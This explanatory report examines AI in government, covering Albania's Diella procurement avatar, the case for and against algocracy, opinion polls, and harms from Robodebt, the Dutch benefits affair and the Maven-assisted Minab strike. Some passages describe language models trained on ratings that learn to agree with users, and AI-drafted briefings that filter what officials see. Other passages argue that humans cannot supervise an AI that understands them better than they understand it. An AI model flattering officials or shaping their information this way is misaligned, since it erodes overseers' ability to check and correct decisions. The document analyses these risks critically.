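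He also argues that Albanian procurement is much cleaner than its reputation. At the November presentation he said that in 2012, shortly before his party took power, public bodies had negotiated 31% of their purchases directly, without a competition. The latest figure was 2.4%. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts received only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Small and medium-sized companies won 93% of contracts, twice the EU's share, though he acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure. SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD that assesses public administrations, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

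These numbers are good, but Diella explains little of the improvement. The fall in purchases without competition began long before Diella was built, and most of its role in procurement is still to come. The figures also don't capture the kind of corruption that prosecutors allege at AKSHI. A tender with three bidders counts as competitive even if someone has fixed the result, and a count of contracts treats an order of school chairs the same as a motorway. In late 2025, EU officials reported progress but called Albania's overall record on anti-corruption standards "problematic," particularly in the award of construction and tourism contracts, according to Alfapress.

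Diella introduced the new model of centralised purchasing by video message at the November event, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The public broadcaster's report, Kalemi's (2026) *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, still called Diella a minister in its headline. Rama announced that a second avatar, Gjoni, would soon join Diella and take on a range of procurement tasks. He also promised that losing bidders would be able to check the file by hand, page by page, and that people would continue to make the decisions, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*.

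This promise is much smaller than the one Rama made in September 2025, and probably wiser, but it gives up most of what made the original attractive. Diella's immunity to bribes would protect a decision only if Diella made it. If an official makes it, a company can bribe the official, whatever the software recommends. The official might instead approve everything Diella proposes, like the housing minister who signs ninety evictions a day. The software would then have the effective power that Rama told the United Nations it should not have. Nobody can tell which will happen until the system is running and officials have had the chance to reject its evaluations.

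Rama's offer to let losing bidders check the file is the most useful safeguard in the plan, since nobody has a stronger reason to look for mistakes, but it depends on companies being willing to complain. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Diella may be immune to intimidation, as Rama says, but the alleged threats targeted a bidder, and bidders could still be intimidated when Diella scores their offers.

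## Would machines govern better than people?

Rama wanted a machine to judge tenders because a machine has no cousins. The case for letting AI govern a whole country applies the same thought to everything else that politicians do. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. The best government is the one that best serves the interests of everyone under it.
2. Human politicians often do this badly, because they are self-interested, ill-informed and slow.
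3. An advanced enough machine could weigh everyone's interests, take in far more evidence and decide faster.
4. So people would be better off if such a machine governed them.

Few people would dispute the second premise. Miller's complaint about the 422 pages probably applies to most legislatures, and Lechterman adds fatigue, self-deception and dishonesty to politicians' failings. Elections only partly correct for this, because a vote carries so little information. Parties offer bundles of policies, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees a bundle suits the people who choose it. A voter who likes one party's tax plan and another's hospital plan has to give up one of them.

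Some evidence also supports the third premise, and part of it comes from a critic, Danaher. He notes that algorithms already predict better than human experts in certain fields and could catch tax evasion that understaffed revenue agencies miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities because it leaves less room for officials' unconscious prejudice. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build the same prejudice into the software, but he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce that prejudice.

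The faults of present systems don't refute this premise, because it is about what a machine could do. Lechterman accepts that if engineers fixed those faults, anyone who valued democracy only for its results would have to accept the conclusion too. Handing over power would then be "a moral obligation." Most serious objections therefore concern the first premise, or how anyone would know the machine was serving people well.

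### What people tell pollsters

*European Tech Insights 2019*, by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, found that a quarter of Europeans surveyed in January 2019 favoured "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country." Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. It is unclear why the overall figure was 25% when the eight national figures average 29%. The 2,576 respondents belonged to an online panel that paid them small sums. With about 320 people per country, each national figure could easily be off by five points.

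IE University announced the result under the headline *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), although the question had not mentioned politicians. A respondent might want an AI to plan flood defences and still want a parliament. The university's 2021 figure of 51% came from a different question, about replacing at least some politicians, so the two figures don't show that support doubled in two years.

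American polls vary even more. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey from late 2025 in which 41% of likely voters under 40 said they would take power away from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. The full wording, in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), makes the result less surprising. The pollsters first told the 1,496 respondents that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, then asked a question that began "If AI continues to improve." The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, was not campaigning for AI rule, and one of its directors called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory."

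Support was much lower when the question was more neutral. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 5,023 adults what role AI should play in decisions about governing the country. Sixty percent said none, while 27% wanted it to have some role, including 4% who wanted a big one. Pew's sample included older people, which may explain part of the gap, but the wording surely explains some of it too. Americans also seem to separate knowledge from judgment. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of 1,099 adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions.

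In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do it. Almost half chose an AI that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. When the project asked people to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never set the rules that everyone lives under.

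The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries but were not a representative sample. CIP recruited them online, and two thirds were under 35, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. The 36.6% is close to the 37% that CIP's research director, Agnew, reported from earlier rounds, but CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar statement about local elected representatives, so no single percentage deserves much weight. The gap between 36.6% and 3.7% is stronger evidence because both figures come from the same survey, and it suggests that many people who think AI might make better decisions don't want it to make them.

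The same is true outside politics. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81% of respondents wanted both a human and an AI to read their medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate, and 3% wanted the AI alone. That may be simple distrust, but there are also reasons to refuse government by AI that have nothing to do with accuracy.

### Being ruled well and ruling yourself

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Estlund's objection to AI systems far more capable than humans. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but she still needs the patient's consent to perform it. Likewise, an AI that knew the best tax policy would still need some right to impose it.

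The political theorist Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that power is never used. By that standard, people ruled by a benevolent algorithm would not be free, even if they lived well. Lechterman describes the view of other philosophers, who care more about whether people help make their own laws. They think people who had no part in this would feel alienated from the society those laws created, even if the laws were excellent. Lechterman isn't sure how much weight this deserves, and thinks many people might accept the alienation in return for a dramatic fall in injustice.

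Defenders of AI rule can answer that most citizens hardly rule themselves now. One vote almost never decides a national election, and 48.7% of the people CIP asked said that a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Democracies also give a great deal of power to unelected judges and central bankers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority could justify such power. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People can judge whether it does from its record, without understanding how it reaches its decisions.

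One common argument for democracy is that unequal political power ranks some people above others, as a king ranks above his subjects. Lechterman argues that rule by an AI politician need not put any person above another, because the AI isn't a member of society.

That is true only if no person controls the algocrat, and AKSHI's power over Diella suggests that somebody usually will. The comparison with central banks depends on supervision. A parliament can watch what a central bank does, ask outside economists whether it is doing well, and change its mandate. Rost argues that this supervision fails when an agent understands its supervisors far better than they understand it. People could then no longer assess the AI's record for themselves, so Raz's test would not help. Legitimacy is therefore a strong objection to an AI that nobody can dismiss, but a weak one to an AI that sets electricity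 prices under a law parliament can repeal.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher argued in 2016 that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, and so threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good.

Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store books with books and toys with toys, and anyone could learn the system. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is free space, which wastes less room, but workers can't find anything unless the software tells them where to go. They know roughly what the system is for, but he argues that this is not enough when a government uses algorithms to exercise power over its citizens. If a state is going to audit or punish people, those people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind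 the decision.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that the rules for turning citizens' views into decisions must be evident to everyone. Elections meet this standard unusually well, because a child can understand how to count ballots and observers from rival parties can watch the count. If a language model read a million letters from citizens and summarized what the country wanted, nobody could verify that it had treated every letter equally.

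But human government is often opaque too. Hardly anyone could explain how their country sets hospital budgets, and ministers sometimes give reasons that aren't their real ones. Danaher admits that citizens already rely on experts to interpret many decisions that affect them. He sees this as a compromise that people should try to outgrow, and fears that algorithms will make it worse. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* raises a deeper problem for him. If opacity is wrong only because it breaches duties, and algorithms can't have duties, critics need another explanation of what is wrong with algocracy.

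Danaher considers four ways to keep the benefits of algorithms without the opacity, and doubts that any of them would be enough by itself:

- **Human review.** People can't meaningfully review a system that is too complex to explain. If experts can explain it, everyone else has to trust the experts.
- **Enhancing human minds with drugs or implants.** Even people at the limit of human ability couldn't follow calculations over billions of pieces of data.
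- **Letting citizens record and monitor officials.** This would give citizens more information but wouldn't help them understand the algorithms that officials use.
- **Giving everyone a personal AI assistant.** Danaher draws a lesson here from chess teams that paired a human with a computer. Top-ranked players could be a handicap, because they were too inclined to overrule the machine. Citizens might likewise do best by deferring to their assistants, and so end up understanding no more than before.

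He may be too pessimistic about the assistants. In the CIP survey, 77.2% of respondents said that a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more inclined to take part. If they meant it, some uses of AI would increase participation, and Danaher's second premise would hold only for other uses. But explaining a proposed bus route is much easier than explaining why a model chose it, and a chatbot that describes the route well can still give a plausible but wrong account of why the model chose it.

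### Nobody to vote out

Political scientists often divide accountability into three parts: people can see what an institution did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if it did badly. An AI might do reasonably well on the first two, at least if it kept honest records. The third is harder because software wouldn't care about losing an election or going to prison.

Supporters of AI rule could say that this is wrong about what punishment is for. The threat of removal keeps politicians' ambitions in check, so a machine without ambitions wouldn't need it. If the machine performed badly, engineers could replace it overnight, whereas voters may have to wait four or five years to replace a government. Many politicians who do serious damage also go unpunished and retire on a good pension.

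This is a good answer as long as someone outside the system can tell that it is failing and has the power to replace it. Human governments have several checks, so if parliament misses an abuse, a court or a newspaper may still catch it. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI these checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people understanding what it is doing. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues, described in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more modest claim that human experts and AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder to question.

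Rama said at the United Nations that every decision must have a named person who answers for it. That is much better than nothing for someone harmed by a decision. But if the named official can't check the software, the public will punish someone who had only nominal power, and the system that made the mistake will remain in use.

### Who counts in the calculation

An AI might correctly predict that facial-recognition cameras on every street would prevent 400 burglaries a year. Someone would still have to decide whether that is worth a record of everywhere people go. The decision depends on how much liberty people should give up for safety, which no amount of data about burglaries can determine.

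Politicians can't find the answer in data either, and they often avoid saying what trade-off they have made. An AI would at least need a weighting that is stated or can be discovered. It could also try to learn the weights from citizens. Lechterman discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's proposal for "data democracy", in which a government would use people's purchases, journeys and online searches to infer what they want. This would provide far more detail than a vote. But what people do on their phones late at night often doesn't reflect what they value, and some of their preferences are cruel. Lechterman also points out that people change their minds when they have to defend their views to others, and they don't have to do that if a computer reads their data.

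Even perfect information about what everyone wants would leave the problem of how to combine it. Imagine a town of 100,000 people that tells an AI to choose the budget with the highest average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10. A thousand residents are severely disabled and depend on home care that the town pays for. The AI has two budgets to choose from:

- The care budget keeps the service. The 1,000 people who receive care would score 6.0, and the other 99,000 residents would score 7.0.
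- The bus budget ends the service and spends the money on faster, cheaper buses. The 1,000 would drop to 2.0, and everyone else would rise to 7.1.

The averages are:

Care budget: (99,000 × 7.0 + 1,000 × 6.0) ÷ 100,000 = 6.99

Bus budget: (99,000 × 7.1 + 1,000 × 2.0) ÷ 100,000 = 7.05

The AI picks the buses. It has made no mistake and has no grudge against disabled people. A tenth of a point for 99,000 residents adds up to 9,900 points, and four points for each of the 1,000 adds up to only 4,000. With the same predictions, other measures give other answers:

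| What the town tells the AI to look at | Care budget | Bus budget | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all residents | 6.99 | 7.05 | Buses |
| Average score in an online survey that people in care can't fill in | 7.0 | 7.1 | Buses |
| Score of the worst-off group | 6.0 | 2.0 | Care |
| Number of residents who score below 5 | 0 | 1,000 | Care |

The online survey is perhaps the most worrying row, because the people in care would be missing from the data without anyone having decided to ignore them. Something similar could happen with the plain average. If the 1,000 died or moved away after losing their care, the next year's average would be 7.1, and the AI would record an improvement.

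A more intelligent AI would predict these scores more accurately, but that would only make it more certain about choosing the buses. It might also find a cleverer budget, which is a real advantage. Suppose it found a way to keep the care and still improve the buses a little, so that the majority scored 7.05 and the people in care stayed at 6.0. The average would be 7.04, and the AI would still reject this budget for the one that ends the care. The plain average counts a point lost by people in care the same as a point gained by anyone else. Somebody has to choose how much the lost points count, and the original care budget wins only if each one counts as much as about 2.5 points for everyone else.

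A referendum could go the same way. The bus budget benefits 99% of the town, so it would win easily if everyone voted purely in their own interest. Majorities have often abandoned small groups, so voters wouldn't necessarily do better. But people don't always vote in their own interest, and the 1,000 could campaign, take the town to court or invite the local paper to see what a day without care is like. They could persuade people that average satisfaction is the wrong thing to maximise. An AI instructed to maximise it would have no reason to act on that argument, although the people who write its instructions might.

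The town could instead tell the AI to maximise the average but never let any group fall below 5. That rule would be sensible and would save the care service. It would also be a political decision about what the town owes its most vulnerable residents, and the AI would carry it out.

### Three possible futures

In the essay that Interaksyon republished, Lechterman describes three ways in which AI could take over politicians' work. The mildest is to elect chatbots to the offices that humans hold now. Chatbots have no desire for money or glory and can talk to every constituent at once. But they can invent facts, and a member of parliament has to negotiate with colleagues, supervise staff and take responsibility for what goes wrong. Better AI agents could eventually do more of the negotiating and supervising, but they could not take responsibility. If the other members were still human and voters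 could remove the chatbot at the next election, most of the objections to AI rule would apply only weakly.

Under Hidalgo's proposal, citizens' personal AI agents would replace politicians. This best answers the complaint that people don't rule themselves, provided the agents represent them faithfully. It does little for the residents who depend on home care. If 99,000 agents each pressed for their own citizen's interests, they could easily agree on the buses without any of those citizens having to meet the people who lost their care.

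Algocracy removes citizens from the process altogether, so every objection applies to it in full. It is also the only one of the three that fully applies the argument for AI rule, because it lets the machine overrule people whenever its decisions would be better than theirs. Anyone who accepts that argument but wants to stop at electing a few chatbots must value something besides good results, or doubt that the machine would deliver them.

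Lechterman himself would rather use AI to improve human judgment, which is close to what nearly half of the CIP participants chose. His example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that has helped trial groups find common ground on divisive subjects. In the town, such a tool could show councillors that the better buses would leave 1,000 people four points worse off each, and help them look for a budget that avoids that loss. The council might still vote for the buses, but it would have to do so in public, and the families who lost their care would know which councillors to vote against.

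## What happened where governments let automated systems decide?

Some automated systems have had far more power in practice than Diella, though none was called a minister. In Australia, software calculated debts for hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who did not owe them. In the Netherlands, software helped choose which families to investigate for benefit fraud, and in 2026 the US military used software to select targets in Iran. In all three cases, people kept the legal authority to overrule the software, as the housing minister does when she signs her ninety evictions.

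### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services designed it to find overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA.

The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit from those amounts, a method known as income averaging.

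Suppose a student lives on benefits for 13 fortnights, then takes a job that pays A$13,000 over the other 13 and claims nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. The system would calculate:

Average income: A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment: (A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight

Debt: A$175 × 13 = A$2,275

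The arithmetic is right, but she owes nothing because she had no income while she was claiming. An expert who examined the method for the official inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The student would then have to prove the system wrong, possibly with payslips from five or six years earlier. Some people couldn't answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying them in their files often lapsed. The government passed some debts to private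 collectors, who had an incentive to mention the penalties for not paying.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. Not everyone paid, and The New Daily (2023) puts the amount wrongfully recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The government's count of victims is higher, at more than 500,000.

Several people could have stopped Robodebt before it began. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the plan would need a change in the law. On February 20, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed a document that mentioned the law might have to change, and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The version that went to the cabinet, which the inquiry found misleading, did not disclose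 that the scheme would use income averaging to determine debts.

After the scheme began, tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and reduced all the averaged debts to zero.

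Ministers let the Robodebt scheme continue even though complaints had reached them. By the end of 2016 the scheme was "the subject of heavy public criticism", according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the inquiry that began in August 2022. The Prime Minister of Australia, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, said that ministers had dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. He leads a rival party and had reason to put it harshly, but the public criticism is also evidence that ministers knew of the complaints. They could treat each one as a dispute over one person's paperwork.

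JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and recommended referring several people for civil or criminal prosecution. The software could do little more than divide, but it had effective power because officials accepted its answer unless citizens proved it wrong.

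### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch system was more sophisticated. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how the tax authority used an algorithm to estimate the risk of fraud in applications for childcare benefit. The algorithm treated dual nationality as one sign of risk. Families with high scores faced strict enforcement and debt collection.

Their treatment there had more to do with rules than with software. For years the authority interpreted the law so strictly that parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might owe all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many with debts they could not pay.

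In theory, case officers could have looked at each file and cleared the family. Niu argues that in practice the risk label created a presumption of guilt that nobody could overcome. Managers could also have intervened. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, so her warning did not reach the top, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

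A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, blamed rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and a lack of effective remedies, as Niu recounts.

A human fraud team selected one of the first known groups of victims, because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. Those parents would have faced the same demands without the algorithm. Niu therefore overstates the algorithm's role in writing that it "blinded the state to the innocence of its own citizens." The algorithm probably did most of its harm by sending more families, disproportionately those with foreign backgrounds, into a process that was already unjust.

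### Who really rules when someone else sorts the papers

*The Chancellor Trap* offers a general explanation of how effective power moves from leaders to the systems that serve them. Niu takes it from the history of imperial China, where emperors had unlimited authority but could not read everything their officials sent them. Three episodes show how intermediaries took advantage of this:

- **Raising the price of disagreement.** In the third century BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, and after that the others were too frightened to contradict him.
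- **Controlling what arrives first.** Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine arrived after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision.
- **Writing the first draft.** The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one person, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Emperors could reject the slip, but usually approved it.

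Niu sees a modern counterpart to each. Training on people's ratings can teach a language model to agree with its user. Search software ranks documents and passes only the top few to the model or the official. The model then writes a fluent draft that is much easier to approve than to check.

A minister might ask such a system whether a new benefit rule is working. The system searches the 4,000 letters the department has received about the rule, summarises the 20 that best match her question and drafts a statement for parliament. If she asks how the rule is saving money, those 20 may not include letters about people losing their homes. She keeps all her formal powers and no one has lied to her, but approving the draft takes a few seconds, while finding out what it left out could take a week. Many officials would also be inclined to trust the draft because of automation bias, the tendency to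 accept a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it.

The welfare cases support parts of this account. In the Netherlands, the risk score determined which process a family entered, and that process largely determined the outcome. In Australia, the debt calculated from averaged income was the default, and the cabinet approved a proposal that left out the most important fact about it. But human officials wrote that proposal, and neither country was using a language model to brief its ministers. The cases are good evidence that sorting people and drafting proposals give power over decisions, but weaker evidence that AI has already taken that power from politicians.

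These cases fit Niu's argument least well where his claims are strongest. He writes that Robodebt's software filtered out "the noise of human suffering" until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. The dates don't support this, since the criticism was public by 2016 and the scheme had ended more than two years before the commission began work. Niu also says that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner, which may be right but can't be checked.

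In the same work, Niu ran a small statistical test on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The test compared each country's yearly United Nations score for online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, with whether a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year. When a country's score was 0.1 higher, the chance of a recorded failure was about 10 percentage points lower. Among countries with recorded failures, the score did not predict how many there were.

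This pattern could arise because digital governments are good at keeping failures out of sight or because they have fewer failures, and Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish the two. The sample is also very small, and the clearest result rests on only six countries. The database includes failures by private companies too, which a ministry's internal procedures would do little to hide. The mechanism is plausible, but this test adds hardly any support for it.

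### Ten thousand officials or one instruction

The power of intermediaries can also protect people. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that a civil service checks its leaders because written law never settles everything, and thousands of officials each use some judgment in applying it. A president can sign an order, but little changes until those officials change what they do, and many of them stay in their jobs longer than any president.

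The Department of Government Efficiency was the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran for Donald Trump. In early 2025 it was reportedly putting sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An official who followed its work told *The Washington Post* that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines."

If 10,000 caseworkers handle benefit claims, a leader who wants to deny benefits to a district that voted against him has to give them an order that many will recognise as illegal. Some will refuse or stall, and at least one will probably send the order to a newspaper. With a single AI system, he needs only one person to change its instructions. The rest of the department may not find out, and the applicants will see only that their claims failed. Schneier and Sanders make the same point about immigration enforcement, where one instruction could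 change whom the state investigates.

They acknowledge that a new government could also use the same central control to carry out what its voters elected it to do. Officials' discretion can undermine good laws or hide prejudice, which is why Zarsky thought automation might protect minorities.

Robodebt shows both the value of this check and its limits. A caseworker who had to approve the student's debt by hand could have noticed that she earned all her income after she stopped claiming benefits, but automatic averaging removed that step. Officials higher up did object in 2015, and the scheme still went ahead. In the Netherlands, many officials applied the harsh rules themselves. Leaving discretion to many officials works best against orders they find shocking, and much less well against a bad policy that looks like routine administration.

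Human officials can also testify after the event. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An AI system could leave excellent records if someone required it to, but they would not include testimony from a colleague who remembers warning that the plan was illegal.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps personnel rank them and choose weapons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, have scanned and summarised documents for it.

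When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

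One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. The UN mission also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Press reports make much of what went wrong fairly clear. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, The Decoder writes, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. Part of the problem was that intelligence systems did not exchange information.

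The military had later chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that it ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, citing "expediency" as the reason, even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If that is accurate, people failed to check even when the software prompted them to. Reviewers also had more to get through, because officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*).

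Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who had compiled target lists over many years and missed public evidence of the school. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (reprinted in Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target.

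These accounts can be reconciled. Human analysts could have labelled the building a naval facility years ago, and Maven could then have recommended it because of that label. In that case, the software would have worked as designed while making an old mistake much easier to act on. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that only establishes who formally had the power to decide. To tell whether that person exercised any judgment, one would need to know what the screen showed, how long they looked at it and how often reviewers rejected a recommendation.

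The Pentagon may be able to answer those questions, but it hasn't done so in public. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school. Investigators submitted their findings in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26.

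Even less is known about Claude's role. *The New York Times* reported that the model does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026). *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government, in a lawsuit over one of Musk's data centres, said it had also used his company's model, Grok, to support strikes on Iran. No public evidence shows whether any language model processed a document about the school.

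An AI company can therefore be unable to say whether its product contributed to the deaths of 120 children, whereas the tenants in the housing example know which ministry evicted them.

### Does delegating killing make life cheaper?

GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* predicts that if governments leave decisions about who lives and dies entirely to machines, "the value of human life is bound to approach zero." It argues that killing gets psychologically easier with distance. A drone pilot firing at a dot on a screen finds it easier than a soldier who can see the victim, and when a machine decides, there is no pilot at all.

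No military in the cases above is known to have delegated killing this completely, so the cases can test only the weaker claim that people value lives less when software does more of the work. The ideal evidence would compare how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept for similar targets with and without the software. The Pentagon has published no such comparison for Iran.

The nearest thing to it comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm:

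| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. That rise could mean commanders were taking less care, or it could reflect looser rules, because shortly before Maven arrived Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where strikes no longer had to meet the same strict standard. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI. The figures don't show that Maven made commanders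 care less, but they also don't support the claim that it made strikes more precise.

An earlier strike shows how the software can endanger people the military would otherwise have overlooked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died and the third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven found the vehicle but could not show that the men in it were harmless, and the commander still had to decide whether to attack.

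As far as anyone has reported, the people who approved the strike in Minab thought there were no children there. Nobody seems to have decided that destroying a naval building was worth the lives of 120 children, so the strike doesn't show the low regard for those lives that knowingly accepting the deaths would have shown.

But people also show what they value by how hard they try to avoid a mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working without a break could have given each target about 14 minutes, which might be enough to confirm what is in a file but not to find out that it is wrong. Many of the targets had been on lists for years, and lawyers had presumably seen them before, so the actual time may have differed. Still, if commanders skipped the rechecks to save time, they accepted a higher risk of killing civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US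 official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. When software makes finding targets faster but checking them stays slow, commanders will be tempted to check less.

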